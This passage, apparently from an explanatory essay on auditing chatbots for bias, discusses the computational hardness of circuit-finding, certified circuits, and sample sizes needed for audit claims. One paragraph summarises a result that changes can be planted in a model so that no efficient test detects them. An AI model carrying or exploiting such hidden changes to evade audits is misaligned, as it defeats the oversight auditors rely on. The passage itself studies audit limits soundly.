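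Some easier versions are still useful. An auditor can quickly check which neurons respond strongly to every text in one set and weakly to every text in another. An auditor can also quickly find a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron known to be essential to doing so. If the neurons are removed one at a time, in any order, some removal must break the output, because the whole network gives the right output and an empty one doesn't. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a point in about 20 checks for a million neurons.

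Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example of how much weaker this is than finding the smallest circuit. Their toy network has two inputs, A and B, and six components, which compute B, A, A, A XOR B, A XOR B, and a constant 0. The output is 1 when an odd number of the components are 1, so it always equals B.

| Circuit | Sense in which it is minimal |
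|---|---|
| Components 1 to 5 | Removing component 1 breaks it, though it also contains components it doesn't need |
| Components 1, 2 and 3 | Removing any one breaks it, but removing 2 and 3 together doesn't |
| Components 2 and 4 | Removing any part of it breaks it |
| Component 1 | No smaller circuit works |

All four circuits reproduce the network perfectly, and the last two have no components in common. An auditor who stopped at the first circuit would have found one component that matters to it and four that it could do without.

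### What worst-case hardness leaves open

A proof that finding circuits is NP-hard shows that no efficient method works on every possible network. But trained chatbots are a tiny and peculiar selection of possible networks, and finding their circuits might be much easier. Satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true, is also NP-hard, yet programs regularly solve large practical instances of it. Adolfi and colleagues show that the single-input version of the circuit problem can be translated into satisfiability, so the same programs might help.

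They accept that real networks may have a helpful structure but think the evidence so far is against it, because current methods often find circuits that are larger than necessary or fail on new inputs.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) cites an earlier finding that one standard method produces markedly different circuits when researchers paraphrase the prompts that define a behaviour. These circuits may be interchangeable, like those Makou and colleagues found, so the differences don't necessarily mean that the search has failed.

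*MechRL* (2026) trained a program to search for circuits across 12 behaviours, and the program then found faithful circuits for behaviours it hadn't been trained on. These circuits reproduce the behaviour but may not be the smallest ones that do, so the result is compatible with the hardness proofs. It suggests that auditors may often be able to find a useful circuit even if they can't find the best one.

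Researchers can also prove some things about a circuit without running every input. Hadad and colleagues join a copy of the circuit to the full network, give both the same input, and use a verification program to prove that their outputs never differ by more than a chosen amount for any input within a set distance of some examples. In their work on image-recognition networks, circuits found by testing samples, without such a proof, could stop matching the network after tiny changes to the image.

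Such a guarantee would cover less of what an auditor wants to know about a chatbot. Images have natural neighbours, such as the same picture with slightly brighter pixels. An application from a nurse and one from a surgeon aren't neighbours in this sense, even if they differ by only one word. The proof also shows only that the circuit matches the network, and both could disadvantage nurses.

Deliberately hidden changes set a firmer limit on what an audit can rule out. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a theoretical result that someone can in some cases plant a change in a model that no efficient test can detect, provided that standard cryptographic assumptions hold. The paper also proves that such a change can sometimes be removed without being detected, though only for tasks whose correct answers follow certain mathematical patterns. We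 cannot infer from either result how well hidden the accidental associations in an ordinary chatbot are.

The fourth premise is therefore less secure than the second and third. The hardness results make it unlikely that any single method will find the smallest circuit for every behaviour of every network, but an auditor doesn't need the smallest circuit to discover that a model gives nurses lower scores.

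### What "fully audited" could mean

Whether a full audit is possible depends on what the auditor claims to show. A precise claim has four parts: the faults covered, the uses of the model covered, the highest failure rate the auditor will accept, and the auditor's confidence that the true rate is no higher. Changing these parts can turn a claim that needs a manageable amount of testing into one that needs far more, or one that no amount of testing could support.

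| Claim | What it would take | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A named fault occurs in at most 0.03% of a stated kind of conversation, with 95% confidence | 10,000 representative tests without a failure | Affordable |
| The same fault occurs at most once in a billion such conversations, with 95% confidence | 3 billion representative tests without a failure | Expensive |
| The model passes one test for every pair in a list of 100,000 concepts | 5 billion tests | Expensive |
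| A named fault never occurs in response to any text of 1,000 tokens | A test of every such text, or a proof that covers them all | Impossible by testing, and no known proof method can do it for a chatbot |
| The model has no objectionable association of any kind | A test for every fault, including those that nobody has described | Impossible |

The last claim fails for a different reason from the one above it. A test needs a criterion for failure, and nobody can write one for a prejudice that hasn't occurred to them, so more computing power wouldn't help. People also disagree about which associations are objectionable, and their views change. An auditor could therefore never certify a chatbot as "fully audited" in this sense.

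### Audits that are good enough

An incomplete audit can still be adequate if it answers a question that somebody needs answered, such as how often a specific fault occurs. The sampling formula gives an upper limit on that rate, but auditors who use a language model to judge the results must allow for its mistakes. If the judge catches only 80% of failures, 10,000 tests without an alarm give a limit of about 0.0375% instead of 0.03%. If it also raises a false alarm in 1% of harmless cases, someone will have to read about 100 flagged conversations to confirm that the model didn't fail.

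Auditors can also compare two versions of a model. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 nurses' applications through the old version and the new one, and 40 decisions change, 30 against the applicant and 10 in the applicant's favour. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 0.2% of the time. The developer has good evidence that the update made things worse for nurses, without having to determine the right decision in any of the cases. However, this method can't reveal a fault that both versions share.

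Finally, an auditor can concentrate on the uses where a fault would do the most harm. A hospital that uses a chatbot to rank job applicants probably has a fixed prompt, a standard form and a short list of jobs, so the auditor has far fewer contexts to cover than in open conversation. To look for a bias as large as the one in the dialect trials, the auditor could run 800 applications from each of two groups. Fifty such comparisons would take 80,000 tests, or 80 seconds at 1,000 tests a second. At the usual 5% threshold, two or three of the 50 would suggest a bias by chance alone, so the auditor should repeat any positive result with new applications. The hospital would need a new audit whenever it changed the prompt or the developer replaced the model.
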